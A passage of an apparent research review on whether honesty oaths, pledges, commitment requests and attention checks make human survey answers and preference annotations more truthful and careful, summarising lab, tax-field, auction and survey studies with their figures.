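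In the seventh study, participants earned money only when two die rolls matched, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time. People who rolled both dice themselves reported a match 32% of the time without an oath and 27% of the time with one. When a partner rolled the first die, the second player reported a match 37% of the time without an oath and 36% of the time with one.

Across all seven studies, people with a partner lied only slightly less if they had taken the oath (d = 0.07), about half the effect on people acting alone. A likely explanation is that a partner provides an excuse, because people who lie for two can call it loyalty instead of admitting to greed. This fits the meta-analysis, in which feeling committed to other people was associated with somewhat more dishonesty (g = 0.17).

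### Why would a promise work?

One explanation is that breaking a promise feels bad. *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026) tested this with an advice game, played mostly by students in Lyon. One player, the Advisor, looked at three hidden cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and told another player, the Investor, how many stars there were. If the Investor chose to invest, the computer picked one of the three cards, and the investment succeeded if that card had a star. Advisors earned 230 tokens whenever the Investor invested and 30 otherwise, so they had a financial incentive to exaggerate.

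All Advisors were instructed to announce the true number. Without an oath, only 9.2% did so in all 18 rounds. Other Advisors first had to type out an oath, swearing on their honour to behave honestly and always tell the truth. Of these, 39.7% were truthful in every round when the Investors didn't know about the oath, and 74.0% were when the Investors knew. The share of individual announcements that were false also fell, from 52.3% without an oath to 27.7% with a private oath and 10.8% with a public one.

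The researchers then checked whether the Advisors were only afraid of looking bad to the experimenters. In one version, an outsider who knew nothing about the experiment handed out the earnings in envelopes, and nobody could connect a broken oath with a person. In this version, 38.7% of Advisors were truthful throughout, almost the same as with an ordinary private oath, so they were apparently not worried about being caught by the experimenters. Advisors who took no oath were also explicitly instructed to tell the truth, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain their lies.

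Kingsuwankul and colleagues also noticed that the oath changed the kind of lies people told. If an Advisor sees one star and announces three, a blank card will expose the lie, but an Advisor who sees one and announces two can blame bad luck. Among Advisors who lied at least once, those under a private oath falsely announced three stars on 15.9% of their opportunities, compared with 27.8% for those without an oath. The two groups told the deniable lies equally often. The researchers infer that oath-breakers avoid creating plain proof, even for themselves, that they have broken their word. The oath might instead have made some of the boldest liars honest, leaving a more timid group of liars, without anyone switching from one kind of lie to the other. The researchers consider a version of this explanation but think it would fit their data only if different changes happened to balance too conveniently.

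A rival explanation is that oaths work by telling people what the rule is. The tax game results fit this well, because the most successful oaths named the report or spelled out what was forbidden. But Zickfeld and colleagues tested these sentences only with a promise attached, not as plain notices, so their results cannot separate the effect of promising from the effect of being told the rule. In the Lyon game, telling people the rule was clearly not enough. However, the instruction there came with the general rules, while the best results in the tax game came from a specific sentence just before the report.

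Involvement is a third candidate, and it overlaps with the others. Ekström and colleagues interpret the failure of the pre-selected "Yes" as a sign that people must choose a promise themselves before a lie can clash with it. But copying out a pledge also requires reading it, and Peer and colleagues found that copying increased attention to the text. Copying might therefore help because people understand the promise better, not because they feel more bound by it.

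Psychologists have also proposed reasons why a declaration might do harm. One is reactance, the urge to do something because somebody has tried to forbid it. Cagala and colleagues measured participants' reactance with a 14-item questionnaire two weeks before or after the experiment. If reactance had cancelled out a real benefit, declarations should have increased cheating among people who scored high and reduced it among the rest. The researchers found no such pattern, even for the declaration that mentioned exclusion.

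A pledge could more plausibly do harm by changing what people believe about others. Being asked to sign one can suggest that dishonesty is common, as it may have done in the exams. That would do the most harm where people had assumed everyone was honest, and little where they already expected cheating. By the same reasoning, telling people that most others are honest should reduce lying. One of the successful oaths in the tax game told participants that 89% of people in similar studies had reported honestly, but it was not clearly better than the baseline oath, so the statistic may have added nothing.

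### Outside the laboratory

The most impressive figures come from tax authorities. Peer and colleagues describe a 12-month trial in which the British tax office required businesses to accept a declaration in its value-added tax software before they could fill in a return. The tax office reported an extra £200 million in revenue from 1.5 million businesses, about £130 each, for a one-off cost of £8,000. The declaration also reminded businesses that false information could lead to fines and prosecution, so fear of punishment may explain some or all of the increase.

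In the American trial with government vendors, the line added at the top of the form was a promise with no threat. The median vendor declared $445 more in sales, and the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter. The trial in Guatemala found no effect, but this may tell us little about promises, because several other messages in the same pop-up window also failed, including some that had worked elsewhere. Taxpayers may have closed the window without paying attention to it.

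*Promises on the go*, a smaller field experiment, tested whether using the word "promise" makes a difference. Researchers gave people a postcard and a stamp and asked them to promise to mail the card back within a week. 54% mailed it back, compared with 52% in a second group that agreed to do so without the word "promise". People seem to feel about as bound by a plain agreement as by a promise, but the experiment concerned a small favour, and nobody could gain money by lying.

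Hristova, Schmidtke and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral intervention to increase honest responses using pledges*, studied a situation closer to recruiting annotators. They tested an honesty pledge on people who were applying to volunteer and had to state their qualifications. They concluded that the value of a pledge depends on the setting, and argued that the pressure to look suitable may grow when applicants compete for places and a qualification is compulsory. An annotator who must claim a biology degree to join a well-paid project is under the same sort of pressure, so asking for a copy of the degree would be safer than asking for a promise.

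Pledges can also lead the people who collect the reports to drop other checks on cheating. Peer and Feldman, in *Honesty pledges for the behaviorally-based regulation of dishonesty*, warn that relying on pledges might allow more people to cheat. Suppose 30% of people cheat when there are no pledges or checks, 25% cheat with a pledge alone, and 15% cheat with checks alone. An organisation that replaces its checks with a pledge would then raise cheating from 15% to 25%.

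### What could reconcile the results?

The wording probably explains part of the conflict. Participants in the German experiment either acknowledged some principles or promised to obey "the rules", and neither declaration mentioned the number they would later report. They were instructed to enter the number they had drawn, but they were also told explicitly that entering a five would earn €5, so they could enter a false five without quite feeling that they had broken a promise. The signing experiments of 2020 may have had a similar weakness. Peer and colleagues point out that one of those forms had people certify that their information was "valid", which may not mean the same as "honest".

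The delay may also have mattered. In Germany the declaration came before a long survey on an unrelated subject, whereas the oaths in the tax game worked best directly before the report. Together with the wide margin of error, these two differences could explain most of the gap between the German results and the megastudy.

Other differences in design explain less about which promises work. In the tax game, ticking a box was followed by more honesty, while the German participants wrote or typed their own names and lied as much as before. These findings conflict with Ekström's and Peer's results, which suggest that promises work only when people put some effort into them. Whether people are free to refuse also doesn't seem to matter much, since the oath in Lyon was compulsory and had a very large effect.

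Secrecy does not fully explain these mixed results either. Cagala and colleagues cite an experiment by Schild and others in which a promise reduced dishonesty by eight percentage points when the researchers could not see who lied, and had no clear effect when they could. This could explain why a promise worked in Ekström's secret guessing game but failed in Germany, where the computer recorded every number. But a promise also worked in the tax game, where the computer recorded every income.

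The size of the effect in Lyon is the hardest result to explain. The oath there was general and old-fashioned, and it included the phrase "upon my honor", which had added nothing in the tax game. Yet it was followed by a far larger change than any oath in the megastudy, and the effect of the public oath did not fade over the 18 rounds. Perhaps the oath had more effect because the lie could harm the person hearing it. An Advisor lies to another student, who may lose money by believing the lie, and a public oath is in effect a promise to that student. In the tax game, the only loser was a charity, which would receive a few pence less. In the studies with partners, the other person profited from the lie, and the oath had the least effect. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that kept the oath the same and changed only who stood to lose.

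## Do oaths and sincerity primes make stated preferences more truthful?

Taking an oath before answering a hypothetical question often changes what people say they want, usually by making very large claims rarer. It is harder to show that the new answers are truer, because most surveys had nothing to check them against. A few small experiments could check answers against known values, but their results differ on whether an oath works as well as real money.

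These studies come from economists who try to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner air. Their data resemble preference data more closely than dice rolls or tax returns do, because respondents report a preference that nobody else can observe, and their answer usually has no consequences for them. One common method, the choice experiment, also looks like annotation. People see two or more options that differ in price and other features, and pick one. Researchers use many of these choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to people, typically with a formula from the same family as the Bradley–Terry model.

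### Why people say more than they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice has real consequences. Suppose 100,000 households each say in a survey that they would pay €20 a year for a cleaner lake, but would actually pay only €5. The bias is €15 per household, and a government that trusted the survey would value the cleaner lake at €2 million a year instead of €500,000. Across 87 valuation studies, people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about two, though the gap varies greatly with the item and the method.

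These people need not be lying. A generous answer is free and pleasant to give, and someone who hasn't thought about what else the money could buy may sincerely believe it. One remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which describes the bias and includes a request to avoid it. With an oath, people promise to tell the truth but get no hint about which way answers tend to err.

Either device might lower the amounts people state, but lower answers aren't always more truthful. Someone who would really pay €5 may say €1 after taking an oath because the oath made them cautious. Researchers can check for this by including a comparison group that really has to pay. They can also use an induced value, where they set what an item is worth to each participant by offering to buy it back at a fixed price. They then know the right answer, as a developer does with a golden question.

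### Auctions with a known right answer

*Preference Elicitation under Oath* (Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues, 2010) used induced values in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is sensible to bid exactly what the item is worth. For example, a bidder for whom the item is worth 60 tokens could lose 10 tokens by bidding 80 if the next bid is 70, or miss the chance to buy it for 55 by bidding 50.

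Participants in Paris bid in groups of nine over nine rounds, with values ranging from 24 to 84 tokens. The auction had four versions, each with 18 people. In the first, people received a flat fee and their profits were imaginary. In the second, they kept their profits. In the third, profits were again imaginary, but each person first went alone to a desk where an experimenter offered them a "solemn oath" to sign, committing them on their honour to "tell the truth and always provide honest answers". They were free to refuse, and one did. The fourth combined the oath with real profits.

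Wu and Qin (2019), in *An experimental test of the solemn oath in eliciting sincere preferences*, repeated all four versions with 72 students in Xi'an, China. The table gives total bids as a percentage of total true value, and the slope, which is how much bids rose for each extra token of value. Perfectly truthful bidding would give 100% and a slope of 1.

| Version | Paris, total | Paris, slope | Xi'an, total | Xi'an, slope |
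|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary profits | 104% | 0.79 | 146% | 0.69 |
| Imaginary profits and oath | 104% | 0.97 | 112% | 0.80 |
| Real profits | 106% | 0.86 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Real profits and oath | 106% | 0.76 | 103% | 0.93 |

In Paris the oath left the total of the bids unchanged but made bids follow the true values more closely, so it did more than make people cautious. Most of the improvement came at the lowest values. When the item was worth 24 tokens, people overbid by 45% without the oath and by 10% with it. The share of bids that were exactly right rose from 5.5% to 16%, but about 70% of bids were within 10% of the true value with or without the oath.

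Jacquemet and colleagues could rule out perfectly truthful bidding in three versions, but not in the one that used the oath alone. With 18 people, though, a test can easily miss a real departure from truthful bidding. Each version also ran in a single session, so anything odd about one group could look like an effect of the oath.

In Xi'an, real profits made bids more truthful than the oath did. The oath removed most of the overbidding, but bids still differed significantly from the true values. Wu and Qin found no significant difference only when people had real profits and no oath. The two experiments also gave conflicting results on combining the devices. In Paris, people who had both an oath and real profits bid the least truthfully. The researchers attributed this to payment giving people an outside reason to be honest, which weakens the promise. But in Xi'an the combination did much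 better than the oath alone, which makes this explanation doubtful. In a later Chinese experiment with different auction rules, bids made after a promise to tell the truth did not differ significantly from the true values, while hypothetical bids without a promise did.

A promise therefore seems to bring hypothetical bids closer to the truth when people know exactly what the truth is. An annotator who has just compared two long answers may be much less sure of it.

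### What is a dolphin worth?

The Paris team then auctioned something with no set value, the chance to "adopt" a dolphin through a donation to the conservation charity WWF. Participants first earned money in a quiz, which left them with about €18 each, including their fee. They could bid up to €30. Each version again had 18 people, and no one took part in more than one.

Hypothetical bids averaged €17.43 and real bids averaged €2.98. Hypothetical bids under oath averaged €11.46, so the oath closed about 41% of the gap. The oath also reduced the share of bids above the bidder's earnings from 47.7% to 18.9%.

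Real bids are also an imperfect measure of the truth. More than a quarter of them were zero, and Jacquemet and colleagues suspect that some people who cared about dolphins bid zero to get out of an auction they hadn't chosen to join. If so, the true average is above €2.98, and the oath brought people closer to it than the 41% suggests. That is plausible, but people who didn't want to pay for a dolphin would also have bid zero.

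A cheap talk script lowered hypothetical bids to €9.34, and the script and oath together lowered them to €6.99. But the script told people that hypothetical bids had been more than five times as high as real ones, and asked them to correct for this. Some may have lowered their bids just to comply. Compliance is less likely to explain the oath's effect, because people signed it before they knew what the experiment was about.

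In one variation, people practised on the induced-value auction before bidding on the dolphin. Practice alone reduced the share of unaffordable hypothetical bids from 47.7% to 21.1%, and adding the oath reduced it only to 17.8%. Average bids were still lower with the oath (€11.51 against €15.31), but the difference was no longer statistically clear. An oath may therefore help annotators less if they already know the task well.

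In the other variation, the experimenter explained before offering the oath that insincere answers would bias the research. After hearing this, people bid €12.33 on average, slightly more than those who took the ordinary oath, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This result gives developers little reason to expect that telling annotators how much their honesty matters to the model would strengthen a pledge much.

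The oath had less effect on students in Xi'an, who could bid up to 80 yuan towards a programme to reduce smog. Only 7% of hypothetical bids made without the oath were below 40 yuan, compared with 22% under oath and 100% when the money was real. The oath had a detectable effect, but most students who took it still bid more than anyone did with real money.

### Oaths in surveys

Surveys are closer to annotation than auctions are, because people answer alone and do not compete. In *The truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2013) asked people in Sweden and China what they would pay to reduce carbon emissions, and compared answers given with and without an oath. In both countries, the oath reduced the share of people who said they would pay nothing and the share who named extremely high amounts. Among people willing to pay something, the average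 amount fell in China but not in Sweden.

Fewer extreme answers could mean more truthful ones, because some people say zero to protest against the question and others name a huge sum to look generous. But people who feel watched may also give a moderate figure, whatever they really think. Nobody in the survey had to pay, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier version of *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* gives some support to the first explanation. Without the oath, members of the Chinese Communist Party were more likely than other people to say they would pay something, but this difference disappeared under the oath. Perhaps the oath made party members less inclined to give the answer they thought others expected. The published version puts less weight on such differences and concludes that the oath's effect did not generally depend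 on who the respondents were.

In a survey in Chiang Mai, Thailand, *Contingent valuation responses and hypothetical bias* found that a pledge significantly lowered the average amount people said they would pay, while cheap talk did not. A third method, which asked people how certain they were and relied only on answers with a certainty of 8 or higher, also lowered the average. But if researchers stop counting hesitant people as willing to pay, the average will fall even if every one of them would have paid. The study concludes that pledges and certainty questions could reduce hypothetical bias, but a lower average does not by itself show that answers became more truthful.

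*Referenda Under Oath* (2016) tested an oath on hypothetical votes about whether to fund a public good. People who signed the oath were significantly less likely to vote in favour. The researchers also asked participants how honest they had been, and concluded that the oath made answers more truthful. These self-reports are weaker evidence than an induced value, because someone who has just sworn to be honest has an obvious reason to say they were.

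*Reducing the gap between stated and real behavior in transportation studies* describes two choice experiments with Beijing commuters in which the oath had even less effect. One involved car drivers and the other public transport users, and both asked people to trade off travel time, comfort and cost. The oath did not significantly change how much they would pay for shorter or more comfortable trips, but it did make their answers more consistent. People who had taken it treated a yuan spent on fuel the same as a yuan spent on a congestion charge, as they should if they care only about the total cost.

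The Beijing result is probably the most relevant to preference data, because the commuters chose between options instead of naming a sum. With choices like these, an oath may make people think a little harder without changing what they prefer. The extra thought would still be useful, since contradictory choices make a reward model harder to train.

These techniques can also overcorrect answers. *Are we doing more harm than good?* is a working paper on their use in surveys that might influence a real decision. If respondents think their answers could lead to a new tax, they already have a reason to answer carefully, and a technique that lowers their stated values could make those values too low.

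### Reminders without a promise

de-Magistris, Gracia and Nayga (2013), in *On the Use of Honesty Priming Tasks to Mitigate Hypothetical Bias*, tested a sincerity prime. Before a choice experiment, some people built sentences from words related to honesty. There were seven groups. Some made hypothetical choices, and others made choices that counted.

After the honesty task, the values people placed on the products were not significantly different from those in the paid choices. Both were lower than the values in the other three hypothetical groups. This is stronger evidence than most of the surveys offer because it includes a comparison with paid choices. If the prime had only made people cautious, we wouldn't particularly expect their answers to be close to the real ones. However, when estimates are imprecise, a sizeable difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

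In a later online study, Ohio residents chose between policies to reduce the farm pollution that feeds harmful algae in Lake Erie. Honesty priming did not significantly change how much price influenced their choices. The earlier experiment took place face to face, where people may take an odd word task more seriously. Annotators usually work online, so the Ohio result is the better guide for them. It is also consistent with the failed replication of the Ten Commandments reminder.

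The Ohio survey also tested a cheap talk script. People paid more attention to price in the choices immediately after the script, but the effect shrank as they made more choices, until they behaved like people who had never seen it. The same thing happened in the earlier face-to-face data. If a warning wears off during one short survey, showing it to annotators once at the start of a long shift will probably do very little.

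### Annotators have less reason to exaggerate

Survey respondents overstate what they would pay because a generous answer costs them nothing and makes them look good. An annotator who compares two explanations of photosynthesis has no such motive, since neither choice costs more or looks more generous than the other. An oath can reduce exaggeration in a survey about dolphins because respondents exaggerate a lot, but annotators may hardly exaggerate at all. Annotators paid per task do have a reason to rush, so hasty choices are a more likely problem than insincere ones.

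Some tasks do give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone might enjoy a crude joke but mark the polite answer as better to avoid seeming crude. If the platform measures quality by agreement, others might pick the answer they expect most annotators to choose. The Chinese party members are the closest parallel to these annotators. An oath might help in such cases if it asks for the annotator's own opinion.

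Caution could also distort the data. On many annotation forms, annotators rate how much better one answer is than another, from "slightly" to "much". If a pledge made extreme responses less common, as the oath did in Sweden and China, annotators might choose "slightly better" instead of "much better". A reward model trained on these ratings would then score good and bad answers closer together, even if nobody had been exaggerating before.

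Developers could test for this with an induced value. They could describe an imaginary user who wants short answers without jargon, ask annotators to choose on that user's behalf, and give a random half of the annotators a pledge first. Because the developers would know the right choices in advance, they could distinguish more accurate choices from more cautious ones. The test would provide less evidence about annotators' own tastes. Showing the same pair of answers twice would measure consistency, but that wouldn't establish truthfulness, because someone who always clicks the longer answer without reading it would also be consistent.

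## Do commitment requests and attention checks make survey answers more careful?

Asking people to promise careful answers does little to improve most surveys. In the largest trial, with more than 6,000 people, it made no clear difference to any of 20 signs of carelessness. Promises seem to work better when they rule out a specific act, such as looking up the answer to a quiz question. Attention checks find careless people, but they also flag careful ones. Removing everyone who fails can discard nearly half the data while improving accuracy only slightly.

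In the 1970s and 80s, long before surveys moved online, Charles Cannell and his colleagues had people agree, face to face with an interviewer, to answer conscientiously. In 1981 they defined this commitment as "an overt agreement to work hard to provide complete and accurate information" (quoted in Katz, Virgile and colleagues, 2021, *Can you commit to this survey?*). What worked in an interview may not work online, where there is no interviewer to disappoint.

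*Respondent commitment* describes an online version, tested in a survey about employment in Germany. The researchers could check answers against administrative records, which is rare in this field. They found several promising effects, particularly when comparing people who agreed to commit with people who declined. But people who won't promise to be accurate would probably have answered badly anyway, so part of that gap would exist without any request.

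### Conflicting trials

The best-known recent success has a similar flaw. Qualtrics, which sells survey software, recruited people from five online panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. It asked a random fifth of them, "Do you commit to providing thoughtful answers?" Qualtrics' *Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks* (2022) reports that the request cut the rate of quality problems "by over half".

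Geisen and Poole (2022), in *How Well Do Attention Checks Identify Fraudulent Online Responses*, describe the trial, which produced 3,708 completed surveys. A control group saw no request. Three other groups had to pick a vegetable from a list, type the word "purple", or slow down if they were going too fast. The main comparison was the share of people who failed at least two other quality tests, for example by claiming to know a vaccine maker that doesn't exist or writing nonsense in a text box. That share was 11.0% in the control group and 4.6% in the commitment group.

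However, the 4.6% covers only people who answered "Yes, I will". Another 34 people did not, and 44% of them failed at least two of the quality tests. The control group had no such question, so its least careful members stayed in the figures. Including the 34 gives about 43 failures among 646 people, or 6.7%. This is still clearly better than 11.0%, but the fall is about 40% rather than more than half. The same correction gives 7.8% for the vegetable question and 8.3% for "purple", so the commitment request did not clearly beat ordinary attention checks. Geisen and Poole also did not examine how many people quit partway through, and careless people may be the first to leave.

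The polling company Gallup found no benefit from such requests in a bigger trial in 2023, which Raynes and Marlar describe in *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*. About a third of the 6,178 participants, who came from six panels, saw no request. Another third read that honest answers were important and were asked, "Do you commit to being honest when answering the questions in this survey?" The rest read that statistical methods would check the quality of their answers and were asked to commit to "paying attention". Neither request significantly reduced carelessness overall, on any of the 20 warning signs taken separately, or in any of the six panels.

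Each Gallup group had about 2,000 people, roughly three times as many as a Qualtrics group. If commitment requests generally reduced failures from 11% to 6.7% on a measure like Qualtrics', a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected the drop. In *Evaluating methods to prevent and detect inattentive respondents in web surveys*, Olbrich, Sakshaug and Lewandowski (2024) also asked people at the start of a survey to commit to high-quality answers. They found no effect on their measures of data quality.

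Katz and colleagues at the US Census Bureau asked about half of 158 people "to be as precise and honest as possible". They saw no clear pattern in the quality of people's written answers. Among homeowners answering questions about their mortgages, 26% of those who had committed said they checked their records, compared with 13% of the others. That would be a real gain in accuracy, but only 20 people said they had checked.

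All 75 people who saw the Census Bureau's request agreed to it, which may be part of the problem. Agreeing takes one click, so someone who isn't reading the survey will agree too. About 5% of people failed Qualtrics' request, so it was partly an attention check. Removing those who failed can't explain all of the request's apparent benefit, because a gap remains after adding the 34 people back. Perhaps any question that people have to read makes some of them more alert, since the vegetable and "purple" groups also seemed to do a little better than the control group.

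### Promising not to look things up

Commitment requests have most clearly succeeded in reducing cheating. People who take a political quiz in an online survey can look up the answers, which makes the quiz a poor measure of what they know. Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, tested several ways to prevent this. In one experiment, 845 students answered eight questions and then reported whether they had received any help.

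| What students saw before the quiz | Admitted getting help | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 41% | 5.1 |
| A sympathetic request not to look things up | 22% | 4.5 |
| A request and a 30-second limit per question | 16% | 4.3 |
| A commitment question | 9.5% | 4.4 |

The commitment question was "Will you answer the following questions without help from outside sources?", and only 5 of 222 students said no. Admissions of cheating alone would be weak evidence after a promise, but the students who promised also scored lower and spent less time on each question, as expected if fewer of them searched for answers. The time limit lowered scores about as much even though more students admitted cheating, possibly because it also rushed the honest students.

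Adults outside universities cheated less, so there was less cheating for the promise to prevent. In a sample from the polling firm YouGov, admitted cheating fell from 14% to 6%, but average scores did not change. Scores in the commitment group were more closely related to how many thoughts people could list about gun control and health care, a borderline sign that the quiz became a better measure. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, admitted cheating fell from 6.6% to 1.5%, again with no clear change in scores.

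Clifford and Jerit think these workers seldom cheat because searching takes time they could spend on another paid task. The same pressure to save time would tempt workers to skim, which a promise to avoid outside sources does not address.

The quiz results fit the tax game, in which the oath that worked best named the exact report people were about to make. People know they are breaking a promise when they open a search engine during a quiz, but they may not notice their attention drifting while they read, so a promise to pay attention does less to prevent it.

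### A side effect on educated people

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that a commitment request can improve attention but make some answers less truthful. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, randomly assigned 1,168 Americans to see one of four messages or none. One message asked whether they were willing to read carefully and answer to the best of their ability. A sterner one said that the researchers checked responses and might not use data from people who failed simple tests of reading.

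The survey then included two trap questions, each with a long introduction telling people to ignore the question and tick certain boxes. Among people who had seen no message, 38% passed the first trap, compared with 46% after the commitment request and 66% after the stern message. On the second trap, the figures were 64%, 76% and 79%. The stern message had an advantage here because it told people that such tests were coming. But it also led people to spend longer on the survey and skip fewer questions, while the commitment request had neither effect.

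Seven other questions, on topics such as voting, race and texting while driving, each had an answer that makes a person look good. On average, the commitment request didn't change how many of these flattering answers people gave, but its effect depended on education. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the request led people with a bachelor's degree to give about 0.4 more flattering answers, and people who had not finished high school to give about 0.6 fewer.

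Educated people might really have better habits, so more flattering answers from them could be more accurate. To check, Clifford and Jerit compared answers with official voting records. Among people who had not voted in 2010, 34% said they had. Several of the messages seemed to increase false claims of being registered to vote among graduates and reduce them among people with only a high school diploma.

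The correlation between education and registration was 0.15 in the official records. In people's own answers, it was 0.12 without a message and between 0.25 and 0.36 with one, so the messages made education look more strongly related to registration than it was. These estimates are rough because only 163 people were unregistered in the records. The result is still a reason to test pledges separately on highly educated annotators, who might respond to a pledge by choosing the answer that looks most respectable.

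### Warnings and reminders

Warnings don't reliably make people careful either. Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, gave 812 Mechanical Turk workers a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some first read a warning that the survey could detect careless people, who would lose their pay and might face other penalties. The warning made no clear difference to any of nine measures of carelessness.

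Others had to type out the warning from a picture, which typically took more than three minutes. Their answers were slightly more consistent (d between 0.16 and 0.25 on the measures that improved), although they didn't fail significantly fewer attention checks. But more people quit when they saw the typing task. This group ended with 229 people, compared with 289 who saw no warning and 294 who only read it. Some of the improvement may have come from careless workers leaving. A typed pledge could also make careless workers leave, so tests of one should count the people who quit.

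In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) studied respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey run by YouGov. People who answered too fast, skipped too many questions or wrote nonsense had already been removed. Some of the remaining respondents said they supported both increasing and decreasing spending on the police. A random group of them then saw a message that pointed out the contradiction and asked whether they had meant it.

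Forty-seven percent admitted that they had answered carelessly, but the message did not slow them down on later pages. Of the people who saw it, 33% later contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who did not.

### Kinds of attention check

Researchers who can't prevent careless answers can try to detect them afterwards. In a review, Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues (2024) distinguish direct measures, which are extra questions, from indirect ones, which use the speed and pattern of a person's ordinary answers. The table shows the main types, all of which produce some errors.

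| Check | Example | What it catches and misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | "Please select 'Slightly disagree' below" | Catches people who don't read the line, but random clickers sometimes pass by luck |
| Trap question | A long introduction that tells people to tick only the last box | Also catches people who skip introductions but read questions properly |
| Bogus item | "I have never used a computer" | Catches people who agree with anything, but misses careless people who happen to disagree |
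| Manipulation check | Which of two stories did you just read? | Catches people who missed the story, and some who read it and forgot |
| Seriousness check | Should we include your data in the analysis? | Catches only people willing to admit that they were careless |
| Falsification check | Have you bought this (invented) brand? | Catches attentive people who lie to qualify for a survey |
| Indirect measure | Very fast answers, or the same answer all the way down a grid | Also flags some quick readers and people with consistent opinions |

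Most of these checks test whether somebody has read the text, so an AI agent answering in a person's place can pass them.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how many people fail an attention check. Olbrich and colleagues compared two versions of an instructed item and found that telling people to leave the line blank flagged 16.8 percentage points more of them than telling them to select a particular answer. Luck could explain some of this gap, because people who click at random will sometimes pick the right answer but will never leave the line blank. But if the item had five options, only one in five random clickers would pick the right answer, so luck could explain the whole gap only if 84% of people were clicking at random. Many of the extra people flagged were probably reading to some extent, but missed an unusual instruction or felt that they ought to answer every question.

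Failure rates also varied with the check in other comparisons. In Qualtrics' trial, 1.1% of people failed to type "purple" and 1.6% failed to pick the vegetable. In the 2015 experiment with the warning messages, people who had seen no message were much more likely to pass the second trap than the first. So if a company reports that 5% of its annotators failed an attention check, readers learn little about the annotators unless the company also shows the check.

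The timing of attention checks also matters. Qualtrics recommends a single check near the start of most surveys. But *When Does Attention Collapse?* (2026), which classifies people by how fast they answer, identifies a group who start out attentive and become less so. They would pass an early check and then give poor answers. This is likely to be a bigger problem for annotators, whose shifts last much longer than a typical survey.

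### How many careful people does a check remove?

Researchers normally can't count how many people a check misclassifies, because they don't know for certain who was careless. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, avoided this problem by telling participants how carefully to answer. They showed 357 Swiss conscripts a five-minute video of a man presenting himself, and had them rate his personality on 60 items. They told a random third to answer carefully. They told another third to answer the whole questionnaire as if they had no interest in it and wanted to finish quickly without getting caught, and the rest to do this only for the last third of the items.

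Three bogus items served as the attention check. With the cutoff score set so that 5% of careful people were flagged by mistake, the check caught 47% of those who were careless throughout and 35% of those who were careless only at the end. At the same error rate, a combination of indirect measures, including speed and inconsistency, caught 73% and 69%. These figures are only a guide, because the soldiers were pretending to be careless and may not have behaved like bored workers.

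Suppose 1,000 people take a survey, 10% of them are careless throughout, and the bogus items work as well as they did on the conscripts. The check would remove 47 of the 100 careless people and 45 (5%) of the 900 careful people. So 49% of the 92 people removed would be careful, and 53 careless people would remain in the data.

In general, if c is the share of people who are careless, s the share of careless people whom the check catches and f the share of careful people whom it flags by mistake, then the share of removed people who were careful is

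(1 − c)f / ((1 − c)f + cs).

The result depends heavily on how common carelessness is. Brühlmann and colleagues cite estimates for online surveys from 3% to almost 50%.

| Share of people who are careless | Careful people among those removed, bogus items | Careful people among those removed, indirect measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 77% | 69% |
| 10% | 49% | 38% |
| 40% | 14% | 9% |

A check that works well on a poor online panel could therefore do mostly harm in a small team of conscientious annotators. One remedy is to remove only people who fail two separate checks. If mistakes on the two checks were unrelated, only about 2 of the 900 careful people in the first example would fail both, but so would only 22 of the 100 careless people. Far more careless answers would stay in the data than with a single check.

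### Does removing people improve the results?

Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, examined how removing people who fail attention checks affects the results of experiments. They used online studies that four laboratories ran between 2015 and 2019, each with an attention check after the experiment. They excluded one laboratory's data because it had deleted everyone who failed, which left 66 datasets with 194,433 people. About 40% of them, more than 77,000, had failed their check.

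Removing the people who failed the checks changed the results very little. With everyone included, 57 of the 66 experiments had a statistically significant effect. The count was also 57 without those people, because two experiments gained significance and two lost it. The people who failed had clearly paid some attention. When analysed separately, they showed a significant effect in the expected direction in 22 experiments and in the opposite direction in 5.

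How useful a check was depended on its type. Across all participants, the average effect of the experiments was 0.05 on the researchers' scale. With manipulation checks, the effect was 0.08 larger among people who passed than among people who failed, and with blunt instructed items it was 0.04 larger. With trap questions, the effect was the same in both groups, so failing one did not indicate how a person had responded to the experiment. The result for manipulation checks may overstate their usefulness, because people who were struck by what they read are more likely both to remember it and to react to it.

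Seriousness checks are the closest of these devices to an appeal to honesty. In these studies, participants read that they would receive full payment whatever they answered, then saw the question "Do you believe that your data should be included in analysis?" The effect was 0.02 larger among people who said yes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Removing the financial reason to lie may not be enough, since careless people may not realise how careless they were, or may not read the question.

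A stronger effect in an experiment doesn't prove that the answers were more accurate. Gallup could test accuracy more directly because established figures were available for 24 of its questions. Raynes and Marlar compared four rules for removing people, based on the 20 warning signs. Removing people with at least ten signs cut the sample by 1%, at least six by 10%, and at least two by 44%. The fourth rule removed anyone with at least one of seven key signs, which cut the sample by 46%.

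The overall results hardly changed under any of these rules. The two strictest brought the answers only marginally closer to the established figures. Removal helped more in the worst panels, but the improvement was still fairly small. One likely reason is that a rule strict enough to remove nearly half the sample also removes many careful people. Another is that no check can correct for the kind of people who join a panel. Raynes and Marlar recommend using a few simple measures to remove only the most flagrant cases.

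### Who gets removed?

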